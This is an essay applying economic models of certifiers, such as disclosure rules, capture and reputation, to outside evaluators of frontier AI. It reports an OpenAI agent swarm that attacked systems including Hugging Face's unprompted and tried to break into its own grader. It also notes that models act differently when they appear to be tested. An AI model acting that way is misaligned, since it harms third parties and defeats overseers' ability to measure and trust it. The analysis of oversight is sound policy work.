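# What the Economics of Certifiers Predicts About Independent Evaluators of Frontier AI Models

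## What independent evaluators do and what economists mean by a certifier

An independent evaluator of frontier AI is an organisation that tests the most capable AI models or reviews how their developers manage the risks. It does not belong to any of the developers, the companies that build these models, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and have reasons, some of them good, for keeping part of it private. Outsiders who want to know how dangerous a model is must therefore trust the developer or rely on someone else who has examined the model.

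Economists have studied certifiers since the 1970s. A certifier is a third party that inspects a seller's product, whose quality buyers cannot judge, and tells them something about it, though rarely everything. How much this work can predict about AI evaluators depends on how closely they resemble the certifiers in the theory.

### The work of an evaluator

The most familiar job is testing a model before its release. The evaluator gives the model tasks related to some danger, such as breaking into a computer system, and measures how far it gets. The test can miss a dangerous ability or credit the model with one it lacks, and shallow access makes both errors more likely. A newer difficulty is that a tester may measure behaviour that ordinary users will never see, because a model may respond differently depending on who seems to be giving it the task. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI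 lab, kept the task the same and varied the apparent identity of the person giving it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the effects were small on average, but that answers tended to be more cautious and reasoning longer when the person appeared to work at an AI lab.

Evaluators also review what developers write about themselves. Anthropic, for example, produces risk reports in which it describes the dangers it sees in its own models and argues that they are under control. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the part of the August 2026 report on the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. They relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review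 as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a developer's report can find flaws in its reasoning but are unlikely to find evidence the developer omitted.

Evaluators also investigate after something has gone wrong. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded their work. METR investigated. In July it had published an outline of the questions that a thorough outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might need. The investigator has to establish what the agents did and then why they did it, which is harder but helps predict whether other models would do the same.

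Finally, an evaluator can work inside the company, with access close to an employee's, and so can examine training and internal decisions as well as the finished model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a high level of access to judge how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which nobody could learn by questioning a released model. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". In economics, a certifier is captured when it shades its verdict in favour of the party it inspects.

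People in the field often call all of this auditing, which rather overstates the work, so "evaluator" is a safer word than "auditor". In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR's staff objected to descriptions of their early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits. They called it informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and with no formal expectation that the findings would inform a release decision. Brundage and colleagues reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to audit in this sense yet, at least for the risk of losing human control, because companies do not make structured, standardised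 claims about that risk and there is no settled method for measuring it.

### Who evaluates and who pays

METR and Transluce are nonprofits. Commercial evaluators include Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic has engaged, and Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients (Curi 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Some governments run their own institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

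Donors may fund an evaluator, or the developer may pay for the inspection of its own model, an arrangement known as "developer pays". Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Readers can also pay, as subscribers to consumer-testing magazines do, and an insurer might pay to learn about what it is going to cover. The type of organisation does not determine who pays it, since a nonprofit can accept a developer's fee and a commercial firm can work for a government.

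### The commitments of September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, evaluations that used non-public information depended mostly on private agreements. In January of that year, Brundage and colleagues wrote that these were custom contracts whose terms the public rarely saw, and that developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team ongoing, employee-like access, and the team would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as completed models. Amodei cited bank supervision, in which regulators sometimes sit among a bank's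 employees. The rest of the plan calls for coordination between companies and then between governments, and Amodei regards the evaluators as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei said that the company's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages, do not suffice because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. The evaluators at Anthropic would have the right to publish. The company kept a right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, though it could not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. Chiodo thought that any such right showed the evaluators would not be truly independent. That seems too strong, since some of what an evaluator sees could help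 an attacker. But "proprietary" can be read broadly, and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to determine how broadly.

Later that month, OpenAI set out its own terms for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported four areas to test and seven principles, including giving the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

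On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which now owns the developer xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Under its central terms, quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would set up its own controls and bring in an "independent external auditor" to check that they worked, and a committee of its board would consider the auditor's reports. In its own account of the pledge, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote "auditors or evaluators". The difference in wording matters because an auditor of controls could confirm that a monitoring procedure exists and that staff follow it without ever testing a model.

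The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December, the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

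AI companies have since moved unevenly toward giving outside evaluators more access. In October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and was also working with Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot OpenAI announced in November appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That same month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators, which would legally require what companies now only promise.

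### Seller, buyer and certifier

In economists' account of certification, a seller offers a product, a buyer decides what to pay for it, and a certifier inspects the product and decides what to tell others about it. In a used car sale, for example, the certifier could be a mechanic.

Suppose that half the cars of a certain make are sound and worth $10,000 to a buyer, while the other half have hidden faults and are worth $4,000. Each owner knows which kind he has. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer no more than the average:

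½ × $10,000 + ½ × $4,000 = $7,000.

An owner who won't sell a sound car for less than $8,000 now withdraws. Buyers realize that only the faulty cars remain and lower their offers to $4,000. This is adverse selection, which arises when the seller knows the quality and the buyer does not. The sound car was worth $2,000 more to the buyer than to its owner, and that gain is lost because no sale took place.

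Suppose the owner can choose how well to maintain the car. Spending $1,000 on maintenance would make it worth $2,000 more to a buyer, but if buyers cannot see whether he did so, their offers stay the same, and an owner who plans to sell won't spend the money. Economists call this moral hazard, a seller's incentive to spend too little on quality that others cannot see. Unlike adverse selection, which concerns faults the car already has, moral hazard concerns faults the owner could have prevented.

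A trusted mechanic can solve both problems. If she confirms that the car is sound, the sale goes through, and the inspection is worthwhile as long as it costs less than the $2,000 at stake. If she can also detect good maintenance, the owner has a financial reason to maintain the car. But how well this works depends on her disclosure rule, the policy a certifier sets in advance on which results to publish and in how much detail. She might report every measurement or only that the car passed. She might also report only with the owner's consent, which would let the owner of a faulty car withhold her findings.

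In frontier AI, the developer is the seller and the evaluator is the certifier. The buyers include businesses that pay for the models, governments that both buy and regulate them, and insurers that decide whether to cover the damage. The public is also a buyer in the loose sense that it chooses whether to use the technology and how much of it to tolerate.

Adverse selection applies fairly well to AI developers. A developer knows about internal tests, training methods and near misses that outsiders don't know about. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all of this because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A careful developer and a careless one can therefore look much alike from outside. The fit is imperfect because a developer may not know the quality of its own product, whereas a car owner knows about a faulty gearbox. METR reported that its researchers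 and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence in the October assessment.

Moral hazard appears wherever safety work takes time that customers never see. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that executives pressed for faster testing. Whether or not the report tells the full story, developers have an incentive to release early, because an early release brings in revenue and almost no one outside the company can see an extra month of checks.

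The disclosure rule is the part of the economic model that fits AI evaluation least well. In the textbook case the certifier sets the rule alone, but AI developers usually influence it through a non-disclosure agreement, a right to redact, or, as with the METR review of Anthropic's August report, a right to veto publication.

### Where the comparison strains

Much of the harm that AI might do would fall on people who aren't the developer's customers. A buyer who reads a bad report on a car pays less for it, and sellers behave better because they fear the lower price. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a task unrelated to the company. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The owners of those computers might never have bought anything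 from an AI developer. A business might rationally pay full price for a model that serves it well but endangers strangers. Accurate certificates would then not be enough unless liability, insurance or regulation made the developer bear the strangers' losses.

Many evaluators do not seek profit, whereas economists commonly start with a certifier that wants to earn as much in fees as possible. METR's staff have described their top priority as developing the science of evaluations. An evaluator that does not seek profit still has interests. It may care about its reputation, its donors' approval or its influence on policy, and its staff have friends and careers. Curi reports that critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to the companies they would police and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. AI companies and safety officials reply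 that the research community has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to the work.

The third strain on the comparison with certifiers concerns what developers give evaluators. METR says that it takes no money from frontier developers, but it could not do its most searching work without the access they grant. Access resembles a fee in that a developer that dislikes a report can grant less of it next time. But access doesn't pay salaries, so an evaluator funded by donors can survive a refusal and, if its agreement allows, say publicly that it was refused. Whether the similarity or the difference matters more is an empirical question.

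Three questions from the economics of certification apply to AI evaluators: what a certifier chooses to reveal, how its rigor depends on who pays it, and when a pass/fail grade informs the public better than a detailed report. Mathematical models give exact answers under stated assumptions, and controlled experiments test whether people behave as the models assume. Credit ratings, inspections and product labels add decades of evidence from existing markets. The evidence on frontier AI is more recent and more limited. It consists of the histories of particular evaluators, counts of what they have published and what developers did in response, and enacted or proposed laws that would change who hires them.

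## Theory of what a certifier chooses to reveal

### Silence as bad news

Sellers who can prove that their products are good have a reason to do so, and in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that this incentive leads nearly all sellers to disclose what they know. Suppose a market has equal numbers of used cars worth $10,000, $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000. Each owner has a mechanic's report, which he can show to buyers or withhold but cannot alter. If nobody shows a report, buyers offer the average, $7,000, so the owners of the $10,000 and $8,000 cars do better by showing theirs. Buyers then know that a silent owner's car is worth either $6,000 or $4,000. They offer $5,000, so the owners of the $6,000 cars show their reports too. Buyers can now infer that any car without a report is worth $4,000. Economists call this process unravelling.

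It works only if buyers know that every owner has a report. In 1985 Ronald Dye showed what happens when some sellers may have nothing to show. Suppose that half the owners of each kind of car never had it inspected. These owners are silent through no fault of their own, and their cars are worth $7,000 on average. Owners with bad reports can hide among them. If the owners of the $6,000 and $4,000 cars do so, the average silent car is worth

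(½ × $7,000 + ⅛ × $6,000 + ⅛ × $4,000) ÷ ¾ = $6,333.

The owner of a $6,000 car now gains by keeping quiet, while the owner of an $8,000 car still shows his report, so unravelling stops before every owner discloses. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, review this work and add that unravelling also stops when disclosure is costly.

Frontier AI resembles Dye's case because outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that publishes no outside evaluation of some danger never commissioned one or disliked the result. A right to redact creates the same uncertainty within a report. Some findings really would help an attacker, so a redacted passage is only weak evidence of a bad result. The White House accord reduces the uncertainty, because a company that has publicly promised to hire an auditor will find it harder to claim that it has no report. Staying silent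 should therefore hurt it more.

### A monopolist that reports only a minimum standard

Unravelling concerns sellers who already hold proof of their quality. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies sellers who must get that proof from a profit-seeking certifier. The certifier first publicly commits to a disclosure rule and a fee that does not depend on the result. The seller, who knows the quality exactly, then decides whether to pay for an inspection. If he pays, the certifier learns the quality and reports whatever the rule prescribes. Buyers see the report, or notice that there is none, and pay what they expect the product to be worth. The certifier may reveal very little but never lies, so capture plays no part in the model.

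Lizzeri showed that in a class of certification markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. It can still take a large share of the total gain from trade.

For example, suppose an AI model's quality is its value to a buyer, and every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely. A model with a value below zero does more harm than good, so nobody should sell it. Buyers will not pay for an uncertified model.

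Suppose first that the certifier reports only whether a model is above zero. Certified models range from 0 to 1, so buyers pay the average, ½. The certifier can charge a fee of ½, which every developer above zero is just willing to pay. Half of all developers are above zero, so the certifier earns ½ × ½ = ¼ per developer in the market. This is the entire surplus, because only the models above zero are worth selling, and they are worth ½ on average.

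If the certifier reports exact quality instead, a model of quality q sells for q, and only developers with q above the fee F apply. They make up (1 − F)/2 of the market, so the certifier earns

F × (1 − F)/2,

which is greatest at F = ½ and then equals ⅛. Developers above ½ keep 1/16 between them, the difference between their prices and the fee. The last 1/16 of the surplus disappears, because developers between 0 and ½ have models worth selling but cannot afford the certificate.

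A flat fee causes this result. An exact report is worth 0.9 to one developer and 0.1 to another, and the certifier cannot collect both amounts with a single price. If it pools strong and weak developers by giving them all a pass, the pass is worth ½ to each, and the certifier can charge each of them the full ½.

The public learns very little in this example but loses nothing, because all of the useful models and none of the harmful ones reach the market. More detail would matter if buyers could act on it, as a hospital might when deciding which tasks to give a model.

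If quality runs from 0 to 1, every model is worth selling, so the minimum standard excludes nobody and the certifier needs to report only that the developer hired it. It can still charge ½, because buyers assume that an uncertified model is worthless. Developers pay the certifier to remove a suspicion they would not face if there were no certifier, and *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) calls this kind of certification "parasitic".

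Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that a certifier that can vary its fee with the result can publish everything and earn as much as it would from a thin report with a flat fee. In the example, it would charge 0.9 for a certificate showing 0.9 and 0.1 for one showing 0.1, and collect the same ¼. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators favoured flat fees for credit rating agencies, because a fee that rises with the grade tempts the agency to inflate grades. According to Pollrich and Strausz, a profit-seeking certifier responds to a flat-fee rule by publishing less, though trade and profits stay the same.

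Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can also lead to full revelation, and the example suggests how. Suppose competition has driven fees to zero, and one certifier offers the "above zero" certificate while another offers exact measurements. A developer whose model is worth 0.9 can sell it for ½ with a pass or for 0.9 with an exact report, so it chooses the exact report, as does every other developer whose model is worth more than ½. The models that still carry the pass are then worth ¼ on average, so developers whose models are worth more than ¼ leave too, and so on down. This is unravelling again, now through the choice of certifier. It requires buyers to notice which certifier a developer chose and to think worse of those who chose the vague one.

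So far, quality has been fixed. Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose it. According to McClure's (2015) lecture slides on their model, *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, a certifier that revealed nothing would now earn nothing, because moral hazard would drive quality and buyers' bids to zero. The certifier therefore has to reveal something, which raises quality but leaves it lower than it should be.

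A numerical example shows the shortfall. Suppose quality θ costs θ²/(2t) to build, where t is the seller's efficiency and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Buyers value each additional unit of quality at 1, and building it costs θ/t, so the efficient quality for a seller with t = ½ is ½. Under the certifier's profit-maximizing fee, sellers choose θ = t², so this seller stops at ¼. The fee acts as a tax on quality because it rises with quality. At ¼, additional quality would cost the seller ½ per unit to build and another ½ per unit in fees, which together offset the 1 that buyers would pay. The certifier can earn the same profit by charging a flat fee and issuing a noisy report that reveals the exact quality only some of the time.

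This version suits AI safety better than the original because developers choose how much safety work to do. An evaluator that published only that it had worked with a developer would give that developer no reason to do more safety work.

### Choosing the test and hiding the result

Failed inspections matter when sellers cannot be sure of the result, but they hardly matter in Lizzeri's model, because a seller who knows he would fail doesn't apply.

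*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) studies sellers who can try a demanding certifier first and, if rejected, go to a lenient one later. Its main example is academic journals, which almost never publish lists of the papers they reject. Suppose half of all products are good and worth 1, and the rest are mediocre and worth 0.4. Sellers don't know which kind they have. The demanding certifier passes only good products, the lenient one passes both, and a seller who has to wait for a second attempt loses a tenth of the price.

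If everyone went straight to the lenient certifier, each product would sell for the average, 0.7. But a seller who quietly tried the demanding certifier first would expect

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.815.

So every seller tries it. Buyers realise that a lenient certificate now means the seller was rejected earlier, and they pay only 0.4 for it. The seller's expected income falls to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.68, and all sellers would have been better off with 0.7.

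A law requiring certifiers to publish rejections would solve the sellers' problem. A rejected product would fetch 0.4 from the start, the gamble would be worth 0.68 at best, and sellers would go directly to the lenient certifier. But buyers would then stop learning which products were good. Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory transparency never harms sellers as a group but can help or harm buyers. They add that the case for it would be stronger if buyers were naive.

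Without such a law, certifiers do not disclose rejections, because each seller prefers a certifier that will not expose it. A demanding certifier with market power has a further motive, since hidden rejections cast suspicion on the certificates of its lenient rivals. Publishing failures would not help it charge confident sellers more, either. Certifiers would hide rejections with or without competition, and even if they charged no fees and cared only about market share. What matters, Farhi and colleagues write, is that "the sellers choose their certifiers, not that they pay them". American college entrance tests fit this account. Colleges had more influence than students over the choice of test, and for years the SAT reported a student's earlier attempts. In 2009 its owner began letting students select which scores to send, and critics suspected that it feared losing customers to the ACT,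 a rival test that already allowed this.

Sellers can also choose the test itself. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz 2018; journal version 2019), a seller who does not yet know his product's quality picks a test in private and shows the result only if it helps him. Every test sometimes produces no usable result, so buyers can never be sure that a seller who shows nothing is hiding a bad one. The main result, called the minimum principle, is that sellers end up choosing the test, and which of its results to hide, so that a product with no disclosed result sells for the lowest possible price.

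That sounds perverse, but the used cars show the logic. Let half of all tests yield no result, and let the owners no longer know what their cars are worth. An exact test leaves silent cars worth $6,333, as before. A harder test that certifies only the $10,000 cars leaves them worth $6,571, because more decent cars stay in the silent group. Suppose buyers expect everyone to take the harder test. An owner can secretly take the exact one, show a result of $8,000 or $10,000, and otherwise stay silent and collect $6,571. On average he receives

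¼ × $9,000 + ¾ × $6,571 = $7,179,

instead of the $7,000 he would get by doing what buyers expect. Owners have a reason to switch as long as some other test has a lower silent price, so only the test with the lowest one can last.

If a test reports only whether a car is worth more than $7,000, cars sold without a disclosed result still sell for $6,333, because that price depends only on the results that owners hide. Measuring the value of passing cars more precisely gains the seller nothing on average, so sellers will use a pass/fail test if it is cheaper or more likely to produce a result. DeMarzo and colleagues also find that sellers choose too low a bar, and that a regulator could inform the market better by raising it. A monopolist certifier would set a higher bar than sellers do, but fewer sellers would take the test because of its fee.

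In Lizzeri's model, the certifier reveals little because it has market power, so competition from other certifiers can make reports more informative. DeMarzo and colleagues instead attribute uninformative reports to the seller's choice of test, and their result holds even when no certifier has market power. An observer who sees only pass/fail reports cannot tell which of the two causes is responsible.

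A certifier may even profit from giving sellers an innocent reason to show no report. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, the seller doesn't know the product's quality, certification is costly, and better goods are worth more to a seller who keeps them. If every seller bought a report, buyers would assume the worst of any product shown without one. The certifier earns more by setting a fee at which some sellers go without. Uncertified goods then sell at a fair price, and a report becomes more valuable because a seller can hide a bad one and still sell. Dye assumed that some sellers were uninformed, whereas in this model the certifier's fee leaves them uninformed. Asseyer and Weksler point to US municipal bonds, only about half of which are issued with a credit rating. A regulator who wanted to maximize the information in the market would choose a less precise test that more sellers bought.

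### Finding out what nobody knew

In Lizzeri's model, the seller knows everything about his product, and the certifier only discloses some of that information. A certifier can also discover something the seller didn't know, as a mechanic might by measuring the wear on a tyre. Celik and Strausz separate disclosure from discovery and find that a profit-seeking monopolist treats the two services very differently.

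In their model, a product is of high or low quality, and the seller knows only the probability θ that it is high. Buyers decide how much to purchase based on what they believe about quality, so better information creates value. In the running example, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the value a product generates is the square of the probability that buyers assign to high quality. If buyers learn nothing, they use the average probability, ½, and the value is ¼. If they learn each seller's θ, the value averages ⅓. If they learn the true quality, the value averages ½.

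The certifier can reveal sellers' opinions without testing anything by offering a menu of certificates at different prices. Buyers infer a seller's opinion from the price she pays. A seller with θ = 0.8 pays 0.64 for her certificate and then sells for 0.64. She would also break even with any other certificate, so she gains nothing by pretending, and a little real testing would make honesty strictly better for her. Because sellers pay the certifier everything they earn from the sale, the certifier collects the whole ⅓.

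Testing creates more value, but the certifier cannot keep it. A seller who is almost sure that her product is poor will pay almost nothing for an exact test, so a certifier that wants every seller to take it must give it away. The certifier could sell good tests cheaply only to sellers who doubt their product, but confident sellers would then want the cheap tests too, and it would have to cut what it charges them to keep them from switching. In this example, the certifier earns the most by not testing at all. If the value is θ³ instead of θ², so that knowing the truth matters more, sellers with θ above ¾ get an exact test and the others get a weaker one. In general, a monopolist certifier reveals everything that sellers know and investigates too little of what they don't know.

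Celik and Strausz therefore think that regulators worry too much about conflicts of interest and fees, and should consider setting minimum standards for the tests. They concede that such standards might discourage doubtful sellers from applying.

*Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, October 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, the seller knows nothing that buyers don't, and the certifier wants the highest income it can guarantee whatever buyers expect. In the paper's example, a plot of land is stable with probability ¾, and is worth 1 if stable and 0 if not. An engineer could charge ¾ for a report on the land if buyers expected the owner to buy one. If they expected no report, they would pay ¾ for the land anyway, and good news would add only ¼. The report would then be worth ¾ × ¼ = 3/16 to the owner, so only a price below 3/16 guarantees a sale.

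The engineer can earn more by selling separate reports. Suppose the land is stable if it has no sinkholes or if the soil is compact, and each condition holds with probability ½. He sells a report on each condition for just under ⅛. Whatever buyers expect, an owner who lacks one of the reports gains by adding it, so the engineer is guaranteed nearly ¼. With more and finer reports, his income approaches about 0.35, and together the reports reveal what the land is worth. Haghpanah and colleagues prove that every scheme that reaches the maximum also reveals the land's value.

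Whether a certifier can avoid the thin report this way depends on how the evidence divides. A taller building needs land with both solid ground and compact soil, so selling the two reports separately earns the engineer nothing extra. AI safety looks more like this case, because a clean result on biological weapons is little comfort if the model can hack into a power station. A certifier could in principle invent tests that earn more when sold separately, but separate reports on separate dangers would not.

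The theory's predictions therefore depend heavily on how much a developer knows about its own model. Developers have private knowledge, and a review of a risk report deals mostly with that knowledge. But they know much less about what a model could do with better tools, or how it behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested. The uncertainty that METR and Anthropic researchers shared about the October assessment also suggests that developers' knowledge is limited. A frontier developer most closely resembles the partly informed seller in Celik and Strausz.

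Even that model fits AI evaluation badly in two ways. It assumes that testing costs nothing, but a thorough evaluation of a frontier model takes time and scarce experts. It also treats the seller's choice from the menu as public, while the terms between developers and evaluators have mostly been private. If outsiders could compare those terms, they could infer something about a developer's confidence from its willingness to accept deep scrutiny, before anyone had run a test.

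### Predictions for AI evaluators

According to Lizzeri's account, a profit-seeking evaluator that charges a flat fee should publish little beyond the fact that a developer met some standard, and should reveal less when it has fewer rivals. An evaluator that wants publication has no such motive to withhold results and would be willing to publish exact results for free. But the developer controls access and will grant it only if a report leaves the developer no worse off than refusing would.

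In the worked example, whether a developer accepts an exact report depends on what it would lose by refusing. If buyers won't pay for a model that no outsider has examined, every developer above zero accepts. If buyers still pay 0.4 for unexamined models, developers between 0 and 0.4 refuse, and an evaluator that wants to see those models has to offer a vaguer report or give the developer a veto. The depth of its reports then depends less on its own motives than on how outsiders treat developers that refuse. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) predicts that coarse grades are less likely when the grader doesn't need the seller's cooperation. Camera makers, for instance, cannot stop reviewers from rating their cameras. Evaluations of released models, which anyone can buy access to, should therefore be more detailed than evaluations that need a developer's permission. Reports should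 also become more detailed after a developer has publicly promised to undergo evaluation, because backing out would then be embarrassing.

Farhi and colleagues' argument implies that published evaluations will be more favourable than the full set of evaluations conducted. Donor funding alone will not close this gap, since developers still choose which evaluators get access. The gap should shrink where governments or customers choose instead. Testing this requires counting the evaluations begun, including any that a developer abandoned without telling the public, as well as the reports published. A nonprofit can refuse to sign secrecy clauses, but developers worried about their results may then avoid it, and its published reports will mostly cover developers that expected to do well.

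New discoveries should also be scarce for a different reason. Celik and Strausz's monopolist tests too little because testing reduces its profit. An evaluator that wants to publish would test as much as it could, and the developer would set the limit. Some developers may have more to lose from bad news than to gain from good news, perhaps because a bad result would bring in regulators. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers in that position prefer easy tests, and such developers should too. They should also be more willing to let reviewers read their documents than to allow an unrestricted search of their models for dangerous abilities.

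The economic models disagree about how competition among evaluators affects what they reveal, so this effect is the most useful thing to measure. In Lizzeri's model, reports can become more detailed as the number of evaluators grows, while Farhi and colleagues expect failures to stay hidden regardless. If reports lack detail because sellers choose the test, more evaluators will not make them more detailed either. When developers control access, evaluators may compete by accepting tighter restrictions on what they publish, and reports could become less detailed as the number of evaluators grows. Competition would benefit the public only if someone rewarded developers for choosing a strict evaluator, as an insurer could by charging them a lower premium.

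## Theory of how the payer affects rigor

The certifiers in the models so far may reveal little or use a weak test, but they never pass a product that failed. A certifier that depends on fees from the companies it inspects has an obvious reason to pass failed products. Economists usually reply that reputation will prevent this, because customers will leave a certifier that sells false passes. How well reputation works is mostly determined by how much the certifier stands to lose and how likely it is to be caught.

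### The price of honesty

*Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) works out how much a certifier must stand to lose to stay honest. In the model, a new seller arrives each period with one product. Its quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the seller knows it. The certifier charges a fee for an honest report of the exact quality. Before inspecting, it can instead offer to certify the product at the top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality after using the product, and they never believe the certifier again after one false report.

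Suppose inspections cost nothing and the fee is ¼. Sellers whose products have a quality above ½ buy a certificate, and the remaining products sell for their average value, ¼. The seller of a poor product can get ¼ without a certificate or 1 with a false one, so he will pay up to ¾ for false certification. An honest certifier earns ½ × ¼ = ⅛ per period, so it stays honest only if it values its future business at ¾ or more, which is six periods' profit.

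A fee of ¼ earns the certifier the most, but honesty is slightly easier to sustain at a higher fee. At a fee of 0.29, more of the decent products go uncertified, so uncertified products sell for 0.29 and a false certificate adds only 0.71 to a product's price. The certifier's profit barely falls, and the future profit needed to keep it honest drops to 5.8 periods' worth. So honest certification can require a fee above the ordinary monopoly price. A very cheap evaluator is also a bad sign, because it loses little if it has to close.

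In this model, competition makes honesty harder to sustain. Two certifiers that share the sellers equally earn 1/16 each per period, but the bribe is still ¾, so each now needs future business worth twelve periods' profit to refuse it. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends toward monopoly. But Barnett argues in *Intermediaries Revisited* that a dominant certifier can let its quality slip until users are just short of leaving, because switching is costly and a newcomer needs years to earn trust. In Strausz's model, by contrast, buyers leave after one lie. Frontier AI looks closer to Barnett's case, because few evaluators have experience working with deep access and a government that lost faith in one would have few others to turn to. Barnett sees nonprofits and partnerships as a partial remedy, because their managers have less to gain from letting quality slip.

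Few sellers bribe a certifier with cash. Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the false accounts of the energy company Enron, allegedly received other lucrative work in return. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2013) mention in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* that debt issuers hired raters away from the rating agencies at much higher salaries. An AI developer could offer an evaluator consulting work, a job or another year of access. In Strausz's model, a certifier is easier to keep honest when such favours are worth less to the certifier than they cost the seller. In 2002 the United States banned one such favour by requiring auditors to separate auditing from consulting. But Strausz points out that the ban also took away income that an honest auditor would have been afraid to lose, so it may have made capture more likely.

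A certifier can also protect itself by reporting less. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) shows that a vaguer disclosure rule narrows the gap in price between a good certificate and a bad one, which reduces what a seller will pay for a false certificate.

### An evaluator with five clients

An invented example shows what the reputation argument asks of an AI evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has N clients, all worth the same to it, and one client's model deserves to fail. If the evaluator fails it, that client leaves for good and N − 1 remain. If the evaluator passes it, the truth comes out with probability p and destroys the whole business, so the evaluator can expect to keep (1 − p)N clients. Honesty pays if

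N − 1 > (1 − p)N, which simplifies to pN > 1.

With five clients, the chance of exposure must be above 20%. With twenty it need only be above 5%, but frontier AI does not have twenty large developers. An evaluator that worked for all six companies in the White House accord would still need a chance of exposure above one in six. These thresholds assume that every client pays the same amount. If the client that deserves to fail brings in 60% of the evaluator's income, the chance of exposure must be above 60%.

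The same calculation applies to an evaluator that takes no fees but needs access. Suppose it studies the models of five developers. If it honestly fails a model, it loses access to that developer. If it is caught passing a model falsely, it loses its credibility, which makes its access to all five worthless. The value of access to one developer cancels, just as the fee did, so honesty again requires pN > 1. Donations help only if they reduce the harm to the evaluator from losing access to a developer. An evaluator that can announce that a developer shut it out, and whose donors value the announcement, might lose only half of what the access was worth. The chance of exposure needed to keep it honest would then fall from 20% to 10%.

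An outright false pass is also the easiest kind of dishonesty to expose. An evaluator under pressure is more likely to soften a sentence or leave out a test, and outsiders may never notice. A bad judgement also doesn't always lead to a bad outcome. If an evaluator passes a model that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, there is a 99% chance that no catastrophe will occur, and then only a leak, a rival's test or the investigation of a smaller accident can expose the bad judgement. However, the calculation leaves out conscience, and staff who would resign rather than sign a false report make an evaluator more honest than its finances would suggest.

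### Trusting buyers and shopping for verdicts

In Strausz's model, buyers always discover a lie. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) studies credit rating agencies, where buyers discover a lie only when a borrower defaults. An agency inspects an investment and shows the issuer its proposed rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish. Since nobody pays to publish a bad rating, the agency earns nothing by truthfully giving one. It inflates the rating whenever its fee exceeds the expected damage to its reputation.

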